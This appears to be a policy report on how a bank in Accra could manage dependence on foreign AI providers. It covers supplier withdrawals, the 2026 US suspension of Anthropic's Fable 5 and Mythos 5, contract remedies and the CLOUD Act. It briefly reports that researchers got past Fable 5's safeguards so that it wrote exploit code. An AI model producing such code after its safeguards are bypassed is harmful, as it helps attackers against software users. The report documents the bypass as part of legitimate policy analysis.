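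The largest open models are too big for most small banks to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even if each weight were compressed to half a byte. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the one Verint chose, would need about 16 gigabytes plus working space, which fits on a single good graphics card. The smaller model is a more realistic fallback for drafting credit assessments, and the bank could test it now on old applications.

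Using an open-weight model hosted by another company is a compromise. The bank would avoid buying machines and could move the same model to a different host with little retesting. It could also check the host with a test like *API-TAIL*, because the original weights are available for comparison. But it would still send its applicants' data to an outside company.

### Which rights testing can replace

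Testing can partly replace a right to be told of model changes. With testing alone, the bank learns of a change only after it has happened, perhaps after the new model has drafted some assessments. Advance notice would let the bank test the new version before using it. Testing also requires the bank to save reference outputs from the old model while it is still available, because the bank may lose access once the provider replaces it.

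Tests can show that a model's answers have changed, but not why. The provider may have released a new model, compressed the old one, added an instruction or misdirected some requests. Anthropic attributed the 2025 decline in quality entirely to faults and said that it never lowers quality because of demand. A customer's tests could have confirmed the decline, but an inspector would need the provider's records to confirm the explanation.

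Many incidents don't change the model's answers, so the bank can learn of them only if someone tells it. If an intruder copied the bank's loan files from the provider's servers, the model would draft the next assessment as before. The same would be true if the provider hired a new subcontractor, received a government demand for data or planned to withdraw from Ghana.

The right contract terms also make tests more useful. Because many providers' terms may discourage independent testing, the bank should get written permission to test the model and show the results to its regulator. If the contract also limits how far ratings may shift, the bank could use the saved answers to prove a breach.

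A practice move to another model shows how much notice the bank needs, though it does not oblige the provider to keep serving the bank. If the move takes ten weeks and the provider can end the contract on 30 days' notice, the bank must cover about six weeks with a standby model or with loan officers who can still write assessments themselves.

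## Services withdrawn from foreign customers before 2026

Between 2019 and 2025, American technology companies cut off several foreign customers or announced that they would. Most of these cases involved email, office software or stored files rather than a frontier model, but the customers faced the same problem the bank in Accra would face if its provider stopped serving it.

A supplier may withdraw a service because a government order requires it to, because it reads an unclear order cautiously, or because it has changed its own policy. The customer's options depend on the reason. A customer can dispute the supplier's reading of the law, but it can't expect the supplier to break a clear order, and it may have accepted the supplier's policies when it signed the contract.

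### Adobe in Venezuela

In early October 2019, Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate all their accounts on 29 October. It cited Executive Order 13884, which the White House had issued that August as part of its sanctions against Nicolás Maduro's government.

Adobe interpreted the order as a ban on almost all dealings between American companies and people in Venezuela. But Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order blocked the Venezuelan government's property and did not cover business with private citizens. Adobe's interpretation looks cautious, though the company may have had unpublished legal reasons for it.

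Customers had about three weeks to download their files, although Adobe had known about the order for more than a month before it told them. Its public statements cited the order, not its contracts, even when it refused refunds. Adobe reversed the refusal within days, and The Digital Picture's *Adobe to Deactivate Venezuela Users' Accounts by the End of the Month* (2019) reproduced a new statement that promised refunds to everyone who had bought directly from Adobe. *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* (Thacker, 2019) reported that Adobe also kept Behance, its site for displaying artwork, open to Venezuelans. The order had not changed, so Adobe had presumably been free to pay refunds from the start.

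The US government eventually granted Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 days free. It told business customers that their enterprise licences were not affected.

### Amsterdam Trade Bank and Microsoft

Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Russian-owned Dutch bank, had more than 23,000 private account holders and about €700 million in guaranteed deposits, according to a letter in the Dutch government's gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen. In early April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on the bank and its Russian parent.

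Microsoft then shut down the bank's email accounts. Global Trade Review's *Solvent but bankrupt* reported that Amazon, which supplied cloud services, had given notice of a similar move, but the Dutch magazine Computable reported that both companies had closed off the bank's systems.

American sanctions bind Microsoft, so it had to stop serving the bank at some point. But the bankruptcy trustees argued that Microsoft had a month from 6 April to end the service and cut the bank off before the month was up. If they were right, Microsoft chose the date. Its contract with the bank is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank was entitled to any notice.

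The bank asked a court to declare it bankrupt, and the court did so on 22 April (Rijksoverheid, *Faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank*, 2022), 16 days after the start of the month the trustees described. People had called the bank healthy and solvent shortly before. According to Computable, the Dutch central bank told the finance minister that big software companies had withdrawn their licences and that even an orderly wind-down was no longer possible without software. The sanctions also paralysed the bank's payments, so it might have failed even with its email working.

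The trustees still needed the bank's records to wind it up. They asked a Dutch court for an urgent ruling that would give them full access to the bank's Microsoft systems within 24 hours of service of the judgment and forbid Microsoft to delete any data. According to the law firm VBK, Dutch insolvency law requires anyone who holds a bankrupt company's records to make them readable for the trustee within a reasonable time. The rule covers data in the cloud, and a supplier can't withhold the records because of an unpaid bill.

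On 3 May the court ordered Microsoft to give the trustees access. Microsoft risked a penalty of €10 million a day, up to €100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022) reported that two days later one of the trustees said the two sides had almost reached a deal and he did not expect a fine.

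The trustees' success would be of limited use to a bank that was still operating, because they used a power that belongs to trustees and obtained old records rather than a working service.

### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat and more than 6,750 petrol stations. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns part of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company within days. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and the company lost access to its own stored data.

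Nayara said that Microsoft based its decision to suspend services solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara is an Indian company and Microsoft is American, so the argument has some force. But Microsoft has an Irish subsidiary that must obey EU sanctions. If that subsidiary helped provide the service, Microsoft had a reason to be careful.

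Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025) reported that Nayara complained of receiving no notice, although it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara argued that Microsoft should have given notice before any suspension. The contract is not public, and Microsoft declined to comment on the lawsuit at the time.

Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email company, for internal messages. Rediff could provide new mailboxes but could not recover the emails and files that Microsoft stored, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. Nayara also cut refinery production during this period because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because of the software suspension.

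Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order to restore the service, in a case against Microsoft's Indian subsidiary (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft, formally requiring it to respond. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, just before the next hearing, ending an outage of less than two weeks.

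Nayara then withdrew its petition. ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) described this as an outcome in the refiner's favour. In practice it was, but the judge never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the service. Yadav's *Nayara drops lawsuit as Microsoft restores access* (2025) reported that the court saw no reason to keep the case open and left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred.

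The timing suggests that the lawsuit hastened the restoration. Microsoft's lawyers may also have finished studying the sanctions that week and concluded that the company could continue the service. The case produced no ruling that a bank could cite as precedent.

### The email account of the court's prosecutor

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. By mid-May, Khan could no longer use his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his address, according to a copy of the agency's article on the mailing list of the Italian research centre Nexa (2025).

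Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services "to the ICC". In the same statement, it mentioned "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but did not say who had disconnected him. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial and the staff's account could both be true, because a supplier can remove one user and keep serving everyone else.

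In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told British MPs that the decision to cut Khan off was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so the claim is hard to rely on. The public still doesn't know exactly who switched off the account.

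Under a contract, it would matter whether the supplier or the customer disconnected the employee. If a customer disconnects its own employee because it fears that its supplier will otherwise have to act, the supplier has not suspended anything. A clause requiring notice of suspension would then not apply, and the customer could not claim a breach. Microsoft cited customer confidentiality and did not discuss the ICC's terms.

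The ICC had some warning. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, so the two may have discussed the problem for several weeks before Khan lost the account. Public accounts of the case don't mention a lawsuit or say that the account was restored.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) was preparing for more US sanctions and had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Two weeks later, the United States placed sanctions on the whole institution, a move that Anderson described in *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) as a six-month ultimatum.

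On the same day, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued a general licence, a standing permission for a class of transactions. It covers certain telecommunications and enterprise software dealings with the ICC, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). The court might therefore have been able to keep its old software for a time, but it could not have known this in advance, and the US government can withdraw the licence.

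### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had already barred the use of its models in some countries, including China. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

No government order required Anthropic to restrict sales to Chinese-owned companies. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company argued that China can compel companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad. It also feared that such companies would use its models to train competing ones. These concerns are serious, but the rule treats a Chinese-owned lender in Accra the same as a military supplier in Beijing.

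Anthropic's terms already excluded customers inside China. In 2025 it also barred companies elsewhere that are majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time that an American AI company had limited sales to China, which overstates its novelty given the earlier exclusion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule also applies to customers that reach the models indirectly, such as through an intermediary.

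The announcement mentioned no transition period, no help with moving data and no appeal. Anthropic's right to end any contract on 30 days' notice would make the rule hard to challenge. The company has not published how many customers lost access, and no court challenge has become public.

A customer may also be unsure whether the rule applies to it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Ghanaian bank. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 36 per cent of the bank, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the bank, so Anthropic could reasonably count the bank as Chinese-controlled. The announcement doesn't specify which method applies, and it presents majority ownership as only one example of control.

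Adding shareholders together can also make a difference. Rosneft's stake in Nayara is 49.13 per cent, just short of half. A second investor, Kesani, holds another 49.13 per cent and belongs partly to a Russian investment group. If that group owned even 2 per cent of Kesani, the combined Russian share would be:

49.13% + (2% × 49.13%) = 50.11%

A bank that uses Claude should ask Anthropic how it counts ownership before accepting a large new shareholder, because a share sale unrelated to AI could end the bank's access to the model.

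That same month, Microsoft decided as a matter of its own policy to disable some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a report in *The Guardian* led it to review how the unit used them. The unit lost these services even though it belonged to the government of a US ally. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

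### Where a court or a contract helped

| Case | Main cause | Warning to the customer | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela | Cautious reading of an order | About three weeks | An American licence |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank | Binding sanctions, though the trustees disputed the timing | Unknown | A Dutch court order, for data only |
| Nayara Energy | Cautious reading of foreign sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Probably the petition in Delhi |
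| ICC prosecutor | Binding sanctions on one person | Talks with the court from February | A Swiss email provider |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | The provider's own policy | None in the announcement | No remedy is known |

Local courts appear to have helped where the supplier could lawfully do what the customer wanted. Microsoft could apparently serve Nayara lawfully, since it resumed service. In the Dutch case, it could hand over records even though it could no longer serve the bank normally. No court made a supplier continue a service that a binding order prohibited.

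None of these customers is known to have won damages for breach of contract. Nayara came closest to a contract claim, because it relied partly on its paid licences, but it asked for the service to be restored and dropped the case when that happened.

Each court also had jurisdiction over a Microsoft business in its own country. The bank in Accra has no contract with a local Anthropic company, so it would have to ask a court in California for an urgent order and argue about American sanctions there.

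Suppliers have a financial reason to cut off doubtful customers. In 2023 Microsoft settled with OFAC over software sales that reached sanctioned customers and people in places such as Cuba, Iran and Crimea. Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) puts the settlement at $2.98 million and the maximum penalty at $404.6 million. Those are about 15 times and 2,000 times the $200,000 that the bank in the earlier example could claim, at most, if Anthropic wrongly cut it off. Microsoft's case involved many sales, so these figures exaggerate the risk of serving one doubtful customer, but a careful lawyer at the supplier would still advise cutting the customer off first and studying the order afterwards.

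A customer can reduce this problem with a clause that the supplier can follow without breaking the law. The supplier could promise to identify the order it relies on, apply for a licence if one is available, and keep the service running for as long as the government allows. Adobe's customers benefited from a licence. If the trustees in Amsterdam were right about the month, a promise to keep the service running could have given the bank time to copy its records and perhaps close in an orderly way.

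The clause would not protect the customer against a change in the supplier's own policy. That protection requires a longer notice period and a transition during which the supplier may not apply a new rule to existing customers. A supplier that believes a customer threatens national security is unlikely to agree to wait.

These cases are a poor guide to how often suppliers withdraw services or how customers usually fare. Outsiders know about Nayara's outage because the company sued, and about the Dutch bank's because it collapsed. If Microsoft gave another sanctioned customer three months to leave and helped it move, neither side would have had much reason to publicise it. Other customers may have settled quietly, or accepted a withdrawal because a lawsuit would have cost more than the service was worth. Nobody has published how many foreign customers have lost a service or what share got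 it back.

The customers in the known cases are also unusual. Three cases concern sanctions on a particular company, bank or official, and two of those customers had Russian owners. An ordinary Ghanaian bank is much less likely to appear on a sanctions list. The Venezuelan case is closer to such a bank's situation, because Adobe planned to cut off designers and photographers over a dispute between two governments that did not involve them. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 would affect ordinary customers on a larger scale.

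### Microsoft's European commitments

Microsoft announced European digital commitments on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the story about Khan's email appeared. Dutch MPs cited the announcement in written questions about the case, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. They asked whether American sanctions could also deprive ordinary Dutch citizens of their Microsoft and bank accounts, and whether vital infrastructure was at risk.

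Milward told the British committee in February 2026 that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts, if necessary "all the way to the extreme end", and had committed in its contracts to support customers. It had also created a new governance structure in the EU to increase scrutiny there.

Microsoft's promise to go to court costs customers nothing and is useful to those that could not afford to fight the US government themselves. Microsoft has the legal expertise and money to challenge an order, and the order would be addressed to it.

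But a promise to contest an order is weaker than a promise to keep the service running. Unless a judge suspended the order, Microsoft would have to obey it during the case, which could take years if it went "to the extreme end". A ministry without email would need a replacement within days. Microsoft could also lose, since American courts often defer to the president on national security.

The promise also might not apply if Microsoft withdrew a service based on its own cautious reading of a law, because there might be no order to contest. Nayara's complaint was about Microsoft's judgement, so a commitment to sue a government would not have settled it.

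Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, doubted that any such assurance could work, because the US government has more power over Microsoft than any foreign customer does. Milward answered that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and described Britain as probably Microsoft's second most important market. This is a fair argument for a British ministry, but it is much weaker for a Ghanaian one, because losing that ministry's business would hardly affect Microsoft.

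Milward also mentioned Azure Local, a Microsoft service that can run some kinds of work while disconnected from the company for a period. This might protect a customer better than a lawsuit, because the machines would keep working during the dispute. He did not claim it could run a frontier model, and a customer would still need updates eventually.

The Dutch government's reply, also published by the Tweede Kamer, relied on measures that don't depend on Microsoft, including rules to protect users, support for new cloud companies and cooperation with other governments to give European suppliers larger orders. These will take years, and few smaller countries could pay for them alone.

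The commitments offer little outside Europe. Even the United Kingdom was not yet part of the new governance structure when Milward spoke, though he said Microsoft could include it if the government wanted. He did not mention extending the structure to Africa, Asia or Latin America. His promise to fight in court also concerned government customers, so a private bank would need separate wording even in a country the commitments cover.

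A ministry in Accra could ask Microsoft for the same clause the company gives European governments. Microsoft has already drafted the clause, which would cost it nothing unless an order arrived. The bank could make the same request to Anthropic, but the main protections in Anthropic's standard terms do not include such a promise, and the bank would have only $200,000 a year of business to bargain with.

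## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign customer, including ordinary banks, whereas the sanctions in the Dutch and Indian cases applied to particular companies.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on sale to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer networks.

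Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, or 9:21 pm in Accra, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It disabled both models that day for all customers, including Americans, and kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

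| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale worldwide | Selected organisations |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Off for everyone | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Returning worldwide | Approved US organisations |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was small, but other researchers could repeat the test if they had the report.

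Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, so customers were without it for about 19 days.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services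 in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

The second ground concerns named countries, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the regulations also define organisations incorporated outside the United States as foreign persons. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve the bank in Accra even if an American employee had typed every prompt.

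It is doubtful whether answering a prompt sent from abroad counts as an export. The customer receives text and never sees the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it.

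Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

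Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the department had acted without an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### Who got the models back first

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms first and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". AWS (2026) had launched Fable 5 both on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's announcement did not distinguish between the two, so some customers could not tell whether they would regain access first or later.

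At least one Bedrock customer could use the model almost as soon as it returned. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese company Classmethod, reports that the model answered a request at 3:50 pm Japan time on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in San Francisco. The request went through Bedrock's US route, which uses three American regions. Attempts through the global route failed, for reasons the tester could not identify. A bank whose software used the global route might have had to change its settings and accept processing in the United States.

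GitHub, which offers Fable 5 in its Copilot coding tool, restored the model on 1 July, according to a copy of its announcement on TraeAI (2026). In an undated post, Google Cloud told developers that the model would be "returning soon". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of all three cloud companies regained access soon after Anthropic's own customers did. The delay seems to have been short, but a bank buying through a cloud company had no return date to use in its planning.

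Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, all American. After 30 June nobody needed a licence, so export law apparently no longer prevented Anthropic from serving its other partners, including foreign ones. However, Anthropic was still working with the government on when to readmit them.

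Fable 5 also returned slightly changed. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that the model had become worse. The change would probably not affect a credit assessment, but a bank would still need to rerun its old loan applications to check. Anthropic had announced the classifier only one day before the model returned.

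### Limits on OpenAI's models

On 26 June OpenAI also restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it first offered them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. DW reported that these partners had to be vetted. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and released the models more widely in July.

The accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Mayer Brown describes a government request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". Either way, OpenAI delayed a new product rather than withdrawing one that customers were already using.

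A bank that had prepared GPT-5.5 as a fallback for Claude could therefore have used it throughout June. But the US government limited the newest models of both companies within two weeks, so a second American provider offers little protection against a broader order.

### The suspension under the five questions

The table applies the enforceability test to a foreign bank that bought Fable 5 on Anthropic's standard terms.

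| Question | Audit | Notification | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it written down?** | Only for data controls | Yes, but not in advance | The bank may leave, but gets no transition period |
| **Can it be used?** | Hardly, because the government held the main evidence | Yes | Yes, if the bank has tested another model |
| **Will anyone order it?** | Probably not | Probably unnecessary | No order needed to leave |
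| **May the provider lawfully comply?** | Probably, for its own records | Yes | It may return data, but not keep serving the bank |
| **Does it arrive in time?** | No | No | Only for a prepared bank |

Anthropic's suspension clause, which applied here, promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. Anthropic published its statement on the day of the suspension, and GitHub (2026) told Copilot users on Friday 12 June that the suspension took effect "today". A bank in Accra might not have learned of it until its staff returned on Monday.

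AWS's promises about retiring Claude Fable 5 do not cover a suspension, so they would not have helped customers in this case. On its *Claude Fable 5* page, AWS promises that the model will not be retired before 9 June 2027 and that a legacy period of at least six months will come before retirement.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials made those requests before 12 June, a clause requiring notice of government requests as well as orders could have given customers some warning, though not much, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A provider might refuse such a clause because it would have to disclose a dispute it still hoped to settle.

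An audit of Anthropic could not have revealed the government's full reasons, because the company did not have them. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials at first described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally. An inspector could have examined the letter and Anthropic's own tests, but the audit right in the company's data addendum covers neither.

Members of Congress had to ask for the same information, and a Ghanaian bank had no better way to get it. The *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from four representatives of both parties, requested the factual basis for the order, the criteria for lifting it and the technical evaluations. It also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them to the same standard.

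**Compensation.** Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June apologised to customers or thanked them for their patience, but offered no refunds or fee credits. When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers could use it for up to half their weekly allowance until 7 July, and Anthropic later extended paid subscribers' access to 12 July. This was an introductory offer and did not apply to a bank that paid for direct access by usage.

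One American customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court after its developers in Canada lost access. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that it sued the US government and not Anthropic. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, which could have restored the service, whereas Anthropic's terms exclude liability for suspensions. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

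**Exit.** A bank with a tested fallback could have changed models over the weekend. Opus 4.8 was available under the same contract, while GPT-5.5 would have required a second contract with a new supplier.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that software that automatically adopts the newest model was especially exposed. A bank that had fixed its software to Opus 4.8 would not have had to change anything. The law firm advised customers to trace every system that called Fable 5, including through another vendor, and to check whether their regulators or their own policies required a review before they used a substitute.

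Ghana's slow approval process, usually a disadvantage, would probably have kept the bank in Accra from depending on Fable 5. The country's rules require independent validation and the central bank's approval before a bank introduces AI, and nobody could have finished both in three days.

### What a promise of continuity can and cannot do

If Anthropic had promised the bank in Accra a year of uninterrupted access to Fable 5, keeping that promise on 13 June would have broken American law. Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

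A Californian court would not order a company to commit an offence under American law. An arbitrator in San Francisco would be unlikely to either, and a court would have to enforce the award. A court in Accra might rule for the bank, but it has no power over the engineers and machines that run the model. The bank in Dublin has a contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary. An Irish court might give less weight to an American order, but the subsidiary could hardly supply a model that its parent had switched off.

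A provider that kept serving foreigners because it thought the order was invalid would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. Anthropic complied with the order, objected to it publicly and negotiated.

A contract can still decide who pays for the outage. Courts often excuse a company when a new order makes performance illegal, but the two sides can agree beforehand that the provider will bear some of the cost. Paying or crediting a foreign customer does not give it access to the model. Three terms would have helped in June:

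- **Suspended fees.** The bank stops paying while the model is unavailable. In the earlier example, this would have saved about $10,400.
- **Outages that count towards termination.** If the contract let the bank leave without penalty after ten days, it could have left on 22 June, eight days before the controls ended. The contract should also cancel any remaining minimum commitment.
- **A named substitute.** The provider promises to keep a particular older model available at no higher price, and the bank tests it beforehand. Anthropic could have kept this promise with Opus 4.8, because the order named only two models.

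The substitute is probably the most useful of the three to a bank with loan applications waiting. The provider could not promise it unconditionally, because another order might cover the older model too, so the bank would still need its own fallback.

Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from Americans, so it switched off the models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes selective enforcement as impractical on a shared service. The full shutdown may have helped foreign customers, because it gave American customers a reason to demand the models' return too. If providers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American companies would have less reason to complain.

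### How governments responded

Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access along with everyone else. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that British officials privately saw little willingness in Washington to exempt particular countries. Ghana has less influence in Washington than Britain, so the Bank of Ghana could hardly expect an exemption for Ghana's banks.

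British ministers called for more domestic AI in response. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the suspension as evidence that Britain needed greater "sovereign AI capability". The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* treated access as a question of national resilience. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) described sovereign control as a complex problem.

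The *Financial Times* reported in August that the Cabinet Office had told the business department to urgently assess how the economy and security would be affected if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which relays the report, says the review was due to finish within weeks.

The answer would depend heavily on which models were lost and for how long. Losing one new model for 19 days might do little harm, while losing every American model for a year could stop work in many organisations at once. A central bank could make a narrower estimate for its own sector by asking each bank which processes would stop after a day, a week and a month without its main provider, and what it would use instead.

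The US government and Anthropic agreed to work together more closely before future launches. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and proposed a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard failure is. Ratings would depend on how much a technique helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it.

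Earlier testing could help foreign customers, because a delayed launch harms them less than losing a model they already use. But they have no role in this process. Mayer Brown suggests that the export bureau could instead publish the technical thresholds that would bring a model under export controls. A bank could then avoid building an important process around a model close to those thresholds.

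### Whether the risk was bearable

Most organisations could manage without Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days and older Claude models kept working. Microsoft made Claude generally available to its Foundry customers on 29 June, while the controls were still in force, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). A bank already using Opus 4.8 for credit assessments could have continued through all 19 days without changing anything.

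Some customers had more to lose. Legion called the harm to its business "existential", though it was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly. Axios reported that the loss of access weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own networks had no equally capable Claude model to switch to.

Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* argues that the reversal is not reassuring, because it confirms that a foreign government can turn the service off and on. The newsletter overstates the damage by saying that a British bank or hospital "standing on Claude" lost the service, since the older models still ran. But its main point is sound, because the US government decided which models to stop and for how long, and foreign customers had no way to appeal.

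The outage also looks more manageable now than it did on 12 June, when nobody outside the government knew how long it would last. Suppose a bank needed ten weeks to move to another provider. Starting at once would have meant paying for a move that turned out to be unnecessary after less than three weeks, but waiting would have lost the bank time it needed if the order had stayed in place.

A similar order against Fable 5 in December 2026 would probably do more harm. Customers have had almost six months to build the model into their work, and some will have stopped testing its predecessors. Anthropic will also retire the older models eventually, and a bank that has moved all its work to newer ones may then have no substitute under the same contract.

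## Disputes over who can reach the data

The US government could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic is an American company. For the same reason, American courts and agencies can order Anthropic to keep or hand over the text that foreign customers send to its models. The service keeps running after such an order, so a customer may never notice the order.

Suppose the bank in Accra tells loan applicants that its AI supplier deletes the text of their accounts within 30 days, and the supplier's contract says the same. If an American court orders the supplier to keep that text, the supplier will obey. The bank will then have broken its promise, and perhaps Ghanaian data protection law, through no action of its own.

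### What the CLOUD Act allows

The CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, added section 2713 to title 18 of the U.S. Code. That section requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. If an American company kept a bank's loan files on a server in Accra, but its engineers in California could retrieve them, an American warrant could cover the files.

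The CLOUD Act applies to any company under American jurisdiction, which can include foreign companies that do business in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication White Paper CLOUD Act* describes this as a long-established principle that the Act merely wrote down. A hosted AI model probably counts as a remote computing service, because it processes customers' text on the provider's machines.

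"Control" is harder to define. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) attributes much of the confusion about the Act to the lack of a clear definition. For example, it may be unclear whether an American parent company controls data that only its Irish subsidiary's staff can open.

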